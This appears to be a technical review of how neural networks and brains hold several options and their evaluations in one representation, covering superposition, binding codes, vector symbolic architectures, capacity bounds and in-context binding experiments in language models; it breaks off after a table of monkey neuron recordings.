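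In 1985, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky showed mathematically that this model also has stable states that match no stored pattern. For example, a state can combine three random patterns by setting each unit by majority vote. This state agrees with each pattern on three quarters of the units, so its overlap with each (the average product of corresponding entries) is 0.5. The input to each unit is then half the sum of its three votes, which has the same sign as the majority, so no unit changes. With two patterns, the votes tie on half of the units, and any slight bias towards one pattern grows until the network settles into that pattern. When the network stores few patterns relative to its size and its updates have little noise, equal mixtures of an odd number of patterns are stable and those of an even number are not. As noise increases, the mixtures become unstable before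 the stored patterns do.

An observer who knows the stored patterns can compute each one's overlap with the state, find 0.5 for three of them and about zero for the rest, and name all three. By that test, the state contains three items. But the network's update rule leaves the state unchanged, so the mixture functions as one more memory and the network never retrieves any of the three patterns.

### One uncertain value or several values at once

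Even when the parts of a mixture can be recovered, they may describe a single uncertain thing. *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes* (Zemel, Dayan and Pouget, 1998) compares two cases. A rat may be unsure which of two places it is in, and one would expect brain cells that prefer either place to be active. A monkey may be watching dots that move in several directions, which activates cells that prefer those directions. Both groups of cells can show two peaks of activity, but the rat is in only one place, while the monkey sees more than one motion.

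The standard way of decoding such activity produces a blend because it assumes a single true value. With bell-shaped tuning curves of width $\sigma$ and random spike counts, the decoded position is the average of the cells' preferred positions, weighted by their spike counts, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ divided by the square root of the total spike count. Suppose cells that prefer 1 metre and cells that prefer 3 metres each fire ten spikes, and $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres. The decoder puts the rat at 2 metres, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 metres, even though the rat had no reason to think it was there.

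Treating the activity as a whole distribution recovers both peaks. *Distributional Population Codes and Multiple Motion Models* (Zemel and Dayan, 1998) applied this idea to displays with several motions. But two peaks could still mean either that only one of two motions is present or that both are. *Doubly Distributional Population Codes* (Sahani and Dayan, 2003) argues that earlier codes conflated the first case, uncertainty, with the second, multiplicity, and proposes a code that represents both.

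Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003) describe how it works. A function $\rho(s)$ gives the strength of every direction of motion $s$ that is present, which covers multiplicity. Uncertainty is then a probability distribution over such functions. The average activity of neuron $a$ is

$$f_a = \sum_{\rho} P[\rho]\; g\!\left(\int \phi_a(s)\,\rho(s)\,ds\right),$$

where $\phi_a$ is the neuron's bell-shaped tuning curve and $g$ must be nonlinear. A small example shows why. Take three neurons. One responds only to leftward motion, one only to rightward motion, and one halfway between responds half as strongly to each. The table gives their activities, in that order from left to right, with the halfway neuron in the middle.

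| Scene | Linear $g$ | $g$ squares its input |
|---|---|---|
| One motion at strength 1, left or right with equal probability | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Both motions for certain, each at strength 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Both motions for certain, each at strength 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

With a linear $g$, the first two scenes produce the same neural activity, because only the expected strength of each motion affects the neurons. Squaring separates the scenes, mainly through the middle neuron. Squaring that neuron's input multiplies the leftward strength by the rightward one, and the product is zero unless both motions are present together.

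The evidence from brains is suggestive. Pouget and colleagues report that Treue and colleagues recorded motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys viewing up to five motions at once, and that the responses roughly fitted this scheme. However, there was a hint that the whole population was normalised, instead of each neuron applying its own nonlinearity. The displays varied which motions were present, so they tested how the scheme handles multiplicity more than how it handles uncertainty. Researchers also have not settled on one code, and *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) places Sahani and Dayan's approach in one of three broad families.

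The distinction between multiplicity and uncertainty also applies to choice. Legal chess moves are a multiplicity because they are all available at once, whereas a prediction of the opponent's reply involves uncertainty about a single move. A player usually needs to consider several available moves and an uncertain evaluation of each.

### Belief states in transformers

Some of the clearest evidence that a transformer's hidden state can represent several possibilities is about uncertainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. In one of their examples, the process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle is begins with equal odds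 for the three states. After seeing a 1, the odds are 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that 0 does. If a 0 follows, the remaining possibilities are that 0 is due or that 1 is due, with equal odds. These probabilities are the observer's belief state $\eta$, and the rule for updating it after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

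A belief over three states is a point in a triangle with one state at each corner, and a belief over $n$ states is a point in the corresponding shape with $n$ corners, called a simplex. Each point in a simplex corresponds to exactly one set of probabilities, so mixtures of its corners are never ambiguous, unlike mixtures of the four compass points in their plane.

For a process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues found a plane in a 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations reproduced the intricate pattern of correct beliefs. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network distinguished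 possibilities that mattered only later. But for this process they joined the activations of all layers, so the result is weaker evidence about any single vector.

In both cases, the process is in one hidden state at a time, and the activations represent a belief about which one. To study several unknowns at once, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in the later paper *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. A belief over every combination of their states would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained transformer had room for more dimensions, but about 10 accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, and each process had its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

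Separate beliefs lose information when the unknowns are correlated. If an object is moving either left and fast or right and slowly, the separate beliefs are "left or right, equal odds" and "fast or slow, equal odds", which don't rule out its moving left and slowly. Transformers trained on data with dependencies of this kind still learned separate beliefs first, which made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions for the correlations only with more training. A mixture of two multi-part options might similarly keep every part but lose the information about which parts belong together.

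Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict two interacting agents uses these beliefs separately. They replaced its belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those that the edited beliefs should produce. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions, although some other processes were hard to steer in this way. The result shows that later computation can use beliefs about two agents separately, but not that it can do the same with two rival possibilities about one agent, which is closer to what a choice requires.

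All of these networks were small and trained on artificial data. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for similar structure in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Even without a mixture, a group of features can appear to fill out a simplex just because each feature covers a different kind of context, which Levinson calls a tiling artifact. If the mixture is real, its full set of coordinates should predict the next token better than the best single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test near the corners of the simplex or in its interior. None of the three random control groups passed according to the tabulated results, although one is listed as passing in a caption. One candidate group, apparently related to grammatical person, also responded best to steering, scoring 0.419 against at most 0.358 for the controls.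 But it passed the prediction test only near the corners, where one possibility dominates, and failed in the interior, where a true mixture should matter most. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary.

### The permissive and the strict view

People who study these mixtures disagree, often implicitly, about how much a vector must do before it counts as holding several options. The permissive view requires only a recoverable distribution. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, define a model as reasoning in superposition when its hidden state encodes, in terms of tokens, a distribution over several candidate continuations. (They find that pretrained models usually collapse mixed inputs to one interpretation, but that is a finding about models and leaves the definition untouched.)

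The best argument for this view comes from the update rule for belief states. The product $\eta\, T^{(x)}$ is a sum with one term for each hidden state, so a single step updates every possibility in proportion to its probability, and the system never has to isolate any of them. It doesn't need to do so when it acts, either, because the expected value of an action is also a sum over the possibilities. An ideal reasoner could always work this way, and it would be odd to deny that it was considering several possibilities just because it never examined one alone.

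The definition is too broad. The final hidden state of every ordinary language model produces a distribution over next words, so any uncertain prediction would count as several candidates.

On the strict view, a vector holds several options only if later processing can use each one separately. It isn't enough for an outside observer to be able to decode them. Zemel and colleagues note that other researchers had worked out a rat's location from the activity of 25 of its cells, but this did not show that later stages of the rat's brain did the same. Similarly, an outside decoder can identify the options in the Hopfield mixture, but the network can't use them individually.

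A stronger reason is that to compare options A and B, the network needs one quantity that depends on A and another that depends on B. Suppose A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.1, and a later layer evaluates their average with one linear readout. The result is 0.5, the same as for two options worth 0.5 each, so the layer can't tell which option is better. A nonlinear evaluation of the average can be even further from the options' values. For example, going left or right around a tree may both be good plans, but their average leads into the trunk.

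A belief state can meet this stricter standard if later layers read its coordinates one by one. But probabilities must add up to 1, which limits their use as evaluations. If a network turns its scores into shares of the total, two options worth 0.9 each and two worth 0.1 each both become 0.5 and 0.5. The shares are enough to rank the options, but not to decide whether any is good enough to stop searching. The permissive standard is usually all that matters for predicting the next token, but a claim that a network searches requires the strict one, because searching involves scoring candidates against each other and dropping the ones that do badly.

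## How can a code keep each option tied to its own evaluation?

To compare candidates, a network has to represent which score belongs to which candidate, and plain addition loses this information. Suppose a hidden state describes two possible movements by adding one vector for each of their properties. The options "left, fast" and "right, slow" give left + fast + right + slow. The options "left, slow" and "right, fast" give the same sum, because addition ignores grouping.

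The same thing happens to evaluations. If option A is worth 0.9, option B is worth 0.2, and the network writes both values along one shared direction $v$, the hidden state is

$$h = a + b + 0.9v + 0.2v = a + b + 1.1v.$$

Swapping the values leaves $h$ unchanged, and so does giving each option 0.55. A wider vector doesn't help, because these assignments produce identical vectors at any width. Using a separate direction for every value level would preserve the list of values but not which option has which value. Seven options and seven different values can be paired in 5,040 ways, all of which give the same sum.

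### The superposition catastrophe

When the features red, green, apple and pear are all active at once, they fit a red apple with a green pear as well as a green apple with a red pear. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) gives this example and traces the problem to Frank Rosenblatt, who described a simple form of it in 1961. Neuroscientists including Christoph von der Malsburg later debated the problem in relation to the brain, and it became known as the superposition catastrophe. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) calls the false combinations "ghosts". Seven options, each with its own value, allow 49 pairs, of which 42 are ghosts.

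A network can use a separate unit for every combination, such as "left-fast". Greff and colleagues report that Bowers and colleagues found in 2014 that recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, developed such selective units when trained to remember several objects at once. This suggests that training pushes networks to avoid the catastrophe, though a large model could do so by giving each combination its own direction instead of its own unit.

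Like dedicated features for whole chess moves, a separate direction for each combination of option and value takes little space to store but a lot of computation to produce. With 10,000 options and ten value levels, there are 100,000 combinations, and 30 of them could be active at once in 4,096 dimensions. Greff and colleagues also object that features specific to each object lack a common format, so objects are hard to compare. If "A is worth 0.9" and "B is worth 0.9" have unrelated directions, a later layer has to learn separately that each one means a good option.

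### Value as the strength of the option's own vector

The cheapest remedy is to let the strength of each option's vector represent its value:

$$h = 0.9a + 0.2b.$$

Swapping the values now changes the hidden state. With the four-dimensional $a$ and $b$ from the first example, whose overlap is 0.1, the readouts are 0.92 for A and 0.29 for B, so the order is right. This amplitude code needs no dimensions beyond those that represent the options. For random directions, the typical interference on option $i$ is

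$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \neq i} f_j^2},$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of option $j$.

The trouble is that strength can mean other things. Hersche and colleagues built a system for Raven's matrices, a test in which the solver works out the missing picture in a 3 × 3 grid. Their system represents an uncertain attribute as

$$\sum_k p_k\, b_k,$$

where $b_k$ is the vector for one possible value of the attribute and $p_k$ is its probability. This has exactly the form of the amplitude code, but a strength of 0.9 means that something is probably true, and says nothing about whether it is good.

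Whether the strengths are probabilities or values also matters in later computation. When Hersche and colleagues multiply two such sums, each pair of possibilities gets the product of its two strengths, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.4. That is the correct joint probability if the two attributes are independent. This multiplication let their system process all combinations at once. On the largest grid, the system took 63 minutes for 2,000 puzzles, compared with 15,408 minutes for an unrestricted search, with slightly lower accuracy (96.9% against 97.5%). If the strengths were the values of two steps in a plan, 0.4 would usually be wrong, because the values of successive steps often add.

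Strength may also reflect salience, for example because two layers wrote the same option into the residual stream. This ambiguity can cause errors in the network's own computation as well as in a researcher's interpretation. If the network multiplies value by confidence, an option worth 0.9 with confidence 0.5 gets the same strength as one worth 0.45 with certainty. The product is enough for a single choice by expected value. But a network that can examine an option further before choosing should treat these cases differently, since further examination is useful only for the uncertain option.

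Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. If the vector contained only options, strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 would become indistinguishable from 0.45 and 0.1. As with probabilities, later layers could then recover how the options compare but not how strong each one was. Another component of constant size in the vector could prevent this by serving as a reference.

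A single strength cannot represent several criteria either. A chess move may help the attack but endanger the king. If one number combines both judgements, later layers cannot weigh them differently.

Options with low values are the hardest to read. Suppose a vector has 4,096 dimensions and the repertoire contains 10,000 options, of which nine are active with a value of 0.9 and a tenth is active with a value of 0.1. The typical interference is about 0.042, so around 90 absent options will have readouts above 0.1, and the tenth option can't be distinguished from them. An option worth exactly 0 adds nothing to the vector. This hardly matters if the network only has to pick the best option, but it does matter if the network has to keep a record of options it has already rejected, or find the lowest value, as a chess player does when predicting the opponent's reply.

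A partial fix is to use $1 + \text{value}$ as the strength. The tenth option then has strength 1.1 and is easy to find. But the nine others have strength 1.9, which doubles the interference to about 0.09 and makes it harder to rank options of similar value.

### Tensor products

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a more general solution, the tensor product. It multiplies every component of an option's vector $o_i$ by every component of its evaluation vector $e_i$ and adds the resulting tables:

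$$M = \sum_i o_i\, e_i^{\top}.$$

For the two movements, let left be $(1, 0)$, right $(0, 1)$, fast $(1, 0)$ and slow $(0, 1)$. Then "left, fast" plus "right, slow" and "left, slow" plus "right, fast" give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which a decoder can easily tell apart. To look up A's evaluation, a later layer multiplies $M$ by A's vector:

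$$a^{\top} M = e_A + (a \cdot b)\, e_B.$$

If the vectors for options A and B have an overlap of 0.1, a tenth of B's evaluation leaks into A's. Suitable probes remove the leak completely if the option vectors are linearly independent.

Binding two vectors of length $n$ with a tensor product produces $n^2$ numbers, so a 4,096-dimensional hidden state can hold the result only if each vector has at most 64 dimensions. Binding three vectors, such as those for an option, a criterion and a score, limits each to 16 dimensions, because $16^3 = 4{,}096$.

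Evaluations don't need that many dimensions, though. Suppose each evaluation vector has only three components, $(1, \text{value}, \text{confidence})$. The table then has three columns, each as long as an option vector. The first contains $a + b$, the second $0.9a + 0.2b$, and the third the options weighted by confidence. This is in effect three amplitude codes side by side. Poor options stay visible in the first column, and value is no longer mixed with confidence. But each column has 1,365 dimensions instead of 4,096, so the typical overlap between random options is about 1.7 times as large. Each additional criterion also needs another column.

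### Binding without extra dimensions

Vector symbolic architectures avoid the growth by compressing the table back to the original length. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, describe about a dozen such schemes. In Tony Plate's version, circular convolution, component $j$ of the bound vector is

$$z_j = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} b_k\, a_{(j-k) \bmod d}.$$

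Each $z_j$ is the sum of $d$ entries of the full table along a diagonal that wraps around at the edges. Gayler's scheme keeps only the main diagonal, so it multiplies matching components. If all components are $+1$ or $-1$, every vector is its own inverse, so multiplying a bound pair by one member returns the other.

A small example with eight components shows the steps:

| Vector | Components |
|---|---|
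| left | 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| right | 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| fast | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| slow | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| left × fast + right × slow | 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, 0, 2 |
| left × slow + right × fast | 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 2 |

The two sums differ, and both still have eight components. To find out how fast the leftward option is, we multiply the first sum by "left", which gives (2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, −2). The inner product of this vector with "fast", divided by eight, is 1, and with "slow" it is 0. These vectors were chosen so that the noise cancels.

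In general, multiplying by "left" gives fast + (left × right × slow). The second term looks like a random vector and overlaps slightly with every other vector, so the decoder compares the result with a dictionary of known vectors and takes the best match. Kleyko and colleagues call this step clean-up.

Binding alone doesn't always keep repeated items apart. In Gayler's scheme, the code for a little star and a red star is (little × star) + (red × star), which equals (little + red) × star, the code for one star that is both little and red. Similarly, if a good plan and a bad plan open with the same move, their sum can look like a single plan with two evaluations. Gayler's remedy is to multiply everything that belongs to one item by a tag computed by shuffling the components of that item's vector. This binds each property to every other property of the same item. An option with five properties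 then contributes 25 terms to the sum instead of five, so the noise rises.

These codes can also represent graded values without using strength. Hersche and colleagues encode a number $x$ by raising a fixed random vector $e$ to the power $x$. Binding two such vectors adds their numbers, since $e^x$ bound with $e^y$ gives $e^{x+y}$. A plan whose total value is the sum of its steps' values needs this addition, which the amplitude code gets wrong.

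Hersche and colleagues also showed that an ordinary image network can learn to produce sums of bound vectors. They gave each of 6,600 possible objects a fixed 512-component vector, the product of the vectors for its type, size, colour and position. They trained the network to output the sum of the vectors for all objects in a picture, and a decoder could recover each object's properties from that sum. The researchers chose the code in advance, so the result doesn't show that networks adopt such codes on their own. The network failed on new combinations of familiar properties. A code that mixed multiplication with addition raised its accuracy on these to as much as 72%. Multiplication makes "red square" dissimilar to both "red" and "square", so the bound vector has some of the drawbacks of a dedicated feature.

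### How many bound pairs fit

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, worked out how many pairs such a sum can hold. Suppose $k$ pairs share $d$ dimensions, and a decoder looks up one item and picks the best of $q$ possible answers. The correct answer has an average readout of 1, the wrong ones average 0, and the noise on each is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. The gap is therefore $s = \sqrt{d/k}$ times the noise. For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, they derive

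$$s^2 \approx 4\left[\ln(q-1) - \ln(2\varepsilon)\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \approx \frac{d}{4 \ln\frac{q-1}{2\varepsilon}}.$$

The number of pairs grows in proportion to the width. Frady and colleagues tested the theory on stored sequences of symbols, and it matched their simulations for circular convolution, componentwise multiplication and random matrices. The theory gives the first two rows of this table when applied to options with ten possible value levels. The third row uses Vompa's bound and treats each possible pair as an independent random direction.

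| What the decoder has to do | Pairs that fit in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Find the value of a known option, with a 1% chance of error | 167 |
| Find the values of all the known options, with a 1% chance of any error | 95 |
| Find which of 100,000 possible option–value pairs are present, with a 1% chance of any error | 30 |

Looking up a value is easier when the decoder already has the list of options, because it only has to choose among ten answers. The last row covers the case where a network must also recover the options from the same vector.

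Treating bound pairs as independent is a simplification, because pairs that share a member are related. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove that this relation doesn't change the basic scaling in one relevant case. In that case, each option has a single value, several options may share a value, and the code rounds every component of the sum to $+1$ or $-1$. Testing whether a given pair is present then needs a width of order $k \log(m/\delta)$, where $m$ is the number of symbols and $\delta$ is the failure rate.

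How much of a vector survives in a sum depends heavily on when the network rounds. Clarkson and colleagues show that if a network adds vectors one at a time and rounds after each addition, the first of $r$ vectors agrees with the result on a fraction $1/2 + 1/2^r$ of the components. With five vectors that is 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A residual stream adds its layers' outputs without such rounding, so it avoids this loss.

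The choice of architecture seems to matter less, but it makes some difference. In the experiments reported in *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020), some schemes needed fewer dimensions than others to keep sums of vectors drawn from a set of 1,000 readable. However, the schemes need different amounts of memory per dimension, which probably explains part of the gap. Better decoders also help. Kleyko and colleagues cite methods that recover up to 1.4 bits per component, whereas Plate's original analysis guaranteed 0.16.

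Ten value levels are coarse, and clean-up works only when the possible values form a known list. For continuous values, Frady and colleagues measure how much information a linear readout recovers. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, storing ten options in 4,096 dimensions allows about 4.4 bits per value, enough to distinguish 21 levels. With 100 options, this falls to 2.7 bits, or six to seven levels. A readout that corrects for the overlaps between stored vectors can do much better when there are fewer stored numbers than dimensions. But it has to be tuned to a fixed set of options, and one linear readout can't be tuned to every set that a network might draw from a repertoire of 10,000.

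### A separate place for each option

The most direct remedy is to divide the vector into slots and give each option its own block of dimensions:

$$h = (o_1, e_1 \mid o_2, e_2 \mid \dots \mid o_k, e_k).$$

A code can store each option and its value together in a separate slot of the vector. The contents of one slot don't affect another, and each value belongs to the option in the same slot. Greff and colleagues point out that this is a special case of the tensor product, in which the vector that marks each slot has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

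Slots don't add capacity. If 4,096 dimensions are divided into seven slots, each slot has 585 dimensions and, by Vompa's bound, can hold five active features from a repertoire of 10,000, at a 1% failure rate per slot. That makes 35 features in total, the same as for the undivided vector, but the code now also specifies which features belong together. The drawbacks are that the number of options has a hard limit and an empty slot wastes its dimensions. A limit of seven may be acceptable, since Greff and colleagues cite estimates that human working memory holds only about three to nine objects.

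Using the slots is harder. Some mechanism has to send each new option to a free slot, which requires information about what the other slots contain. An ordinary layer also has different weights for different parts of the vector, so it would have to learn how to evaluate an option separately for each of the seven slots.

Transformers can already solve this second problem by giving each option its own token position, because they apply the same weights at every position. Each option then gets the full width of the residual stream, and one set of weights can evaluate all the options in a common format. Ten options, for example, use ten vectors of 4,096 dimensions. This works best when the text already contains a token for each option, as in a multiple-choice question, but a chess position written as text may have no tokens for the legal moves.

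The network still has to bring the options together to choose one. An attention layer takes a weighted average of what it reads from several positions. Equal weights would bring back the superposition catastrophe, but the weights can depend on each option's value. If the best option receives nearly all the weight, attention copies that option alone, and the network has compared several candidates without putting them into one vector.

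## How many option-value pairs do trained models and brains keep apart?

By Frady and colleagues' formula, a 4,096-dimensional vector has room for about 95 known options and their values. The easiest way to test how many pairs a trained network keeps apart is to list some in a language model's prompt and ask about one of them. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with 30 open models of up to 12 billion parameters in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026). Each prompt lists $K$ entities with a one-token task for each, followed by $D$ tokens of unrelated filler and a question about one entity's task. The model is correct if it scores that task above the other 24 in a fixed pool, so guessing from the pool succeeds 4% of the time.

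### Recall of listed pairs

Ravulapalli and Chadha measure capacity with $k^*$, the smallest $K$ at which recall falls below the midpoint between the model's recall of a single pair and the 4% chance level. For a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time, the midpoint is 50%.

Across the 29 models with a usable result, $k^*$ ranged from 3 to 24. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. Size made little difference in Pythia, an older family, where $k^*$ stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, $k^*$ rose from 3 to 24 between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The experiment could not measure values above 24 because the pool of entities ran out, so the three models that reached 24 may be able to hold more pairs.

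Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that recall declines smoothly as pairs are added, and that a threshold can make this decline look like a sudden limit. The threshold also depends on single-pair recall. The smallest Pythia model recalled a single pair only 7% of the time, so its $k^*$ was noise, and they excluded it.

They then measured full recall curves for 12 models with at most 3 billion parameters. The midpoint grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82. They could no longer detect a difference between older and newer models of the same size, but only three of the models were newer. The two measurements also give different results for individual models, so these capacities are rough. For example, OPT-1.3B has a $k^*$ of 10, but its recall curve crosses the midpoint at about 38 pairs.

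Low values of $k^*$ are also weak evidence of binding. A model that stored the listed tasks but not who each one belonged to could pick one at random. It would be right half the time with two pairs and a third of the time with three, so its $k^*$ would be 2 or 3.

Recall at a fixed number of pairs is easier to interpret. With eight pairs and no filler, recall was between 27% and 96% for eight of the models, compared with 12.5% for picking a listed task at random. If a model always recalls some pairs correctly and picks at random for the others, these figures correspond to 1.3 to 7.6 reliably recalled pairs out of eight. After 256 tokens of filler, recall fell to between 10% and 31%, which is at most 1.7 pairs by the same calculation.

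The filler may not have erased particular pairs. It also lowered the recall of a single pair, by a median of 0.137 across the 12 models with full curves. Measured against the original single-pair recall, filler cut capacity roughly in half. Measured against the lowered single-pair recall, capacity hardly changed. Filler could therefore be making every pair harder to retrieve, whatever the number of pairs. Recall alone can't settle this, as Ravulapalli and Chadha show with a simple model:

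$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a,$$

where $p$ is recall, $b$ is the chance level, $s$ is the probability that the network still has the pair, and $a$ is the probability that it can access a pair it has. Any recall curve fits perfect storage with poor access as well as it fits the reverse.

Based on the interference calculations for superposed vectors, one possible cause of failure is too much overlap between the entities' vectors. Models with less overlap tended to have a higher $k^*$ (a correlation of −0.52), but the 29 models come from only ten families, and the script that measured the overlaps no longer exists.

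Individual errors suggest that crowding among the entity directions is not the main cause of the limit on recall in this experiment. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict which questions seven models would get wrong. Predictions based on a pair's position in the list scored between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap between entity vectors raised the scores by less than 0.005. When a model answered with the wrong task, that task belonged to the most similar entity no more often than expected by chance.

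### How a model finds the right pair

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed an influential account of binding in 2023. As Li and Webb (2026) describe it in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, the model adds the same abstract identifier, called a binding ID, to the vectors of an entity and its attribute. In "Alice friendly Bob tall", Alice and "friendly" share one identifier, and Bob and "tall" share another. When asked about Bob, the model looks up his identifier and retrieves the attribute that shares it.

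This scheme relies on the pairs occupying different token positions. If a network added all four words and their identifiers into a single vector, the result would be

$$\text{Alice} + \text{friendly} + \text{Bob} + \text{tall} + 2\,\text{id}_1 + 2\,\text{id}_2,$$

which is also the sum for a tall Alice and a friendly Bob. Binding IDs therefore solve the binding problem across several vectors, but by themselves they don't solve it within one.

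Feng and Steinhardt tested lists of only two or three groups. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 and studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran a model on two prompts and copied the residual stream at the last token of one run into the other. They chose the prompts so that the new answer would reveal what the copied vector contained:

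- The receiving prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- The donor prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

If the copied vector encodes "the second group in the list", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it contains a pointer to the word "pie" itself, the model should answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, respectively.

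The researchers repeated the test with a donor answer, "cod", that was absent from the receiving prompt, to check that such a pointer differs from a finished answer. The model didn't say "cod" when they copied the vector just before retrieval, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So before retrieval, the vector contained a pointer that needed its target in the prompt.

Earlier work had found that the positional mechanism explained behaviour well with two or three groups. With 20 groups, it still dominated near the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many others came from groups close to the indicated position, suggesting that the model located the position only roughly. The other two mechanisms made up for some of this. The lexical one mattered most when the question asked for the last word of a group, and the reflexive one when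 it asked for the first. Attention only works backwards through the text, so the first word of a group can't take in information about a partner that comes later.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in a small formula that predicts the model's answer probabilities. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the formula scored about 0.95 for Gemma-2-2b. A precise positional mechanism alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all answers as equally likely. The blurring of positions in long lists also fits Ravulapalli and Chadha's finding that a pair's position predicts errors.

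The copied vector contains up to three kinds of pointer to one answer. It doesn't need to contain the other 19 groups, because the model can reach them at their own tokens. According to earlier studies summarised by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a model gathers the information about each group at that group's last entity. A list of 24 pairs is therefore spread over at least 24 vectors. The number of pairs a model can recall from its prompt measures how well it stores and finds information across positions, not how much one residual stream vector can hold.

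### Two pairs in a single vector

One of Li and Webb's networks comes closer to testing a single vector. They trained small networks, both transformers and a multilayer perceptron, from scratch on two entity–attribute pairs followed by a question about one entity. The perceptron, a plain network without attention, received the whole sequence as one vector of 1,024 numbers. When Li and Webb intervened on the binding IDs, the answer switched to the other entity's attribute 100% of the time in both the perceptron and the transformer.

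This network held both pairs in one vector, kept them apart, and used the binding to answer. But the vector began as 16 separate blocks of 64 numbers, one per token position, so each word started out separate from the others. Later layers could mix the blocks, and Li and Webb leave open how the perceptron implements the binding. They tested at most two pairs, so the experiment doesn't establish an upper limit.

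Whether networks learned such a mechanism depended on the training data. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the intervention switched 23% of answers, but with larger vocabularies it switched nearly all of them. The rate also fell to 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. In the small transformers that Ravulapalli and Chadha trained on their own task, doubling the number of pairs multiplied the typical training time by four to six among successful runs.

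### From attributes to evaluations

In all these experiments, the model is given the attribute that belongs to each entity, whereas a network that searches has to compute the evaluations itself. Good recall of listed attributes shows that a model can do part of what search requires.

Comparing options also takes more than recalling the value of one. A model that recalls any one of seven values 90% of the time would recall all seven only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. A model may also report a different value from the one it uses. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* describes a test in which a model read a colour and applied a rule that depended on it. Changing one subspace of the hidden state always changed the colour the model reported but did not change the conclusion it drew from the rule. Changing another, nearly orthogonal subspace did the reverse. By analogy, a direction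 that controls the value a chess model reports for a move might have no effect on which move it plays.

A direct test would give the model options whose values it has to work out, change one evaluation, and check that the choice shifts while the other evaluations stay the same. Ravulapalli and Chadha outline a similar test for listed attributes and suggest intervening at a token late enough for information about both the entity and its attribute to be available.

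### Two offers in a monkey's brain

Research on monkeys comes closer to this requirement, because the animals have to judge the offers themselves. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, analysed recordings from six macaques that chose between two gambles, each with its own probability and size of juice reward. The gambles appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. The monkey then saw both again and chose one by looking at it. The researchers used the choices to estimate each gamble's value to the animal.

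The recordings cover 929 neurons in five regions involved in reward:

| Region | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 242 |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 156 |
| Pregenual anterior cingulate cortex | 255 |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | 152 |
| Ventral striatum | 124 |

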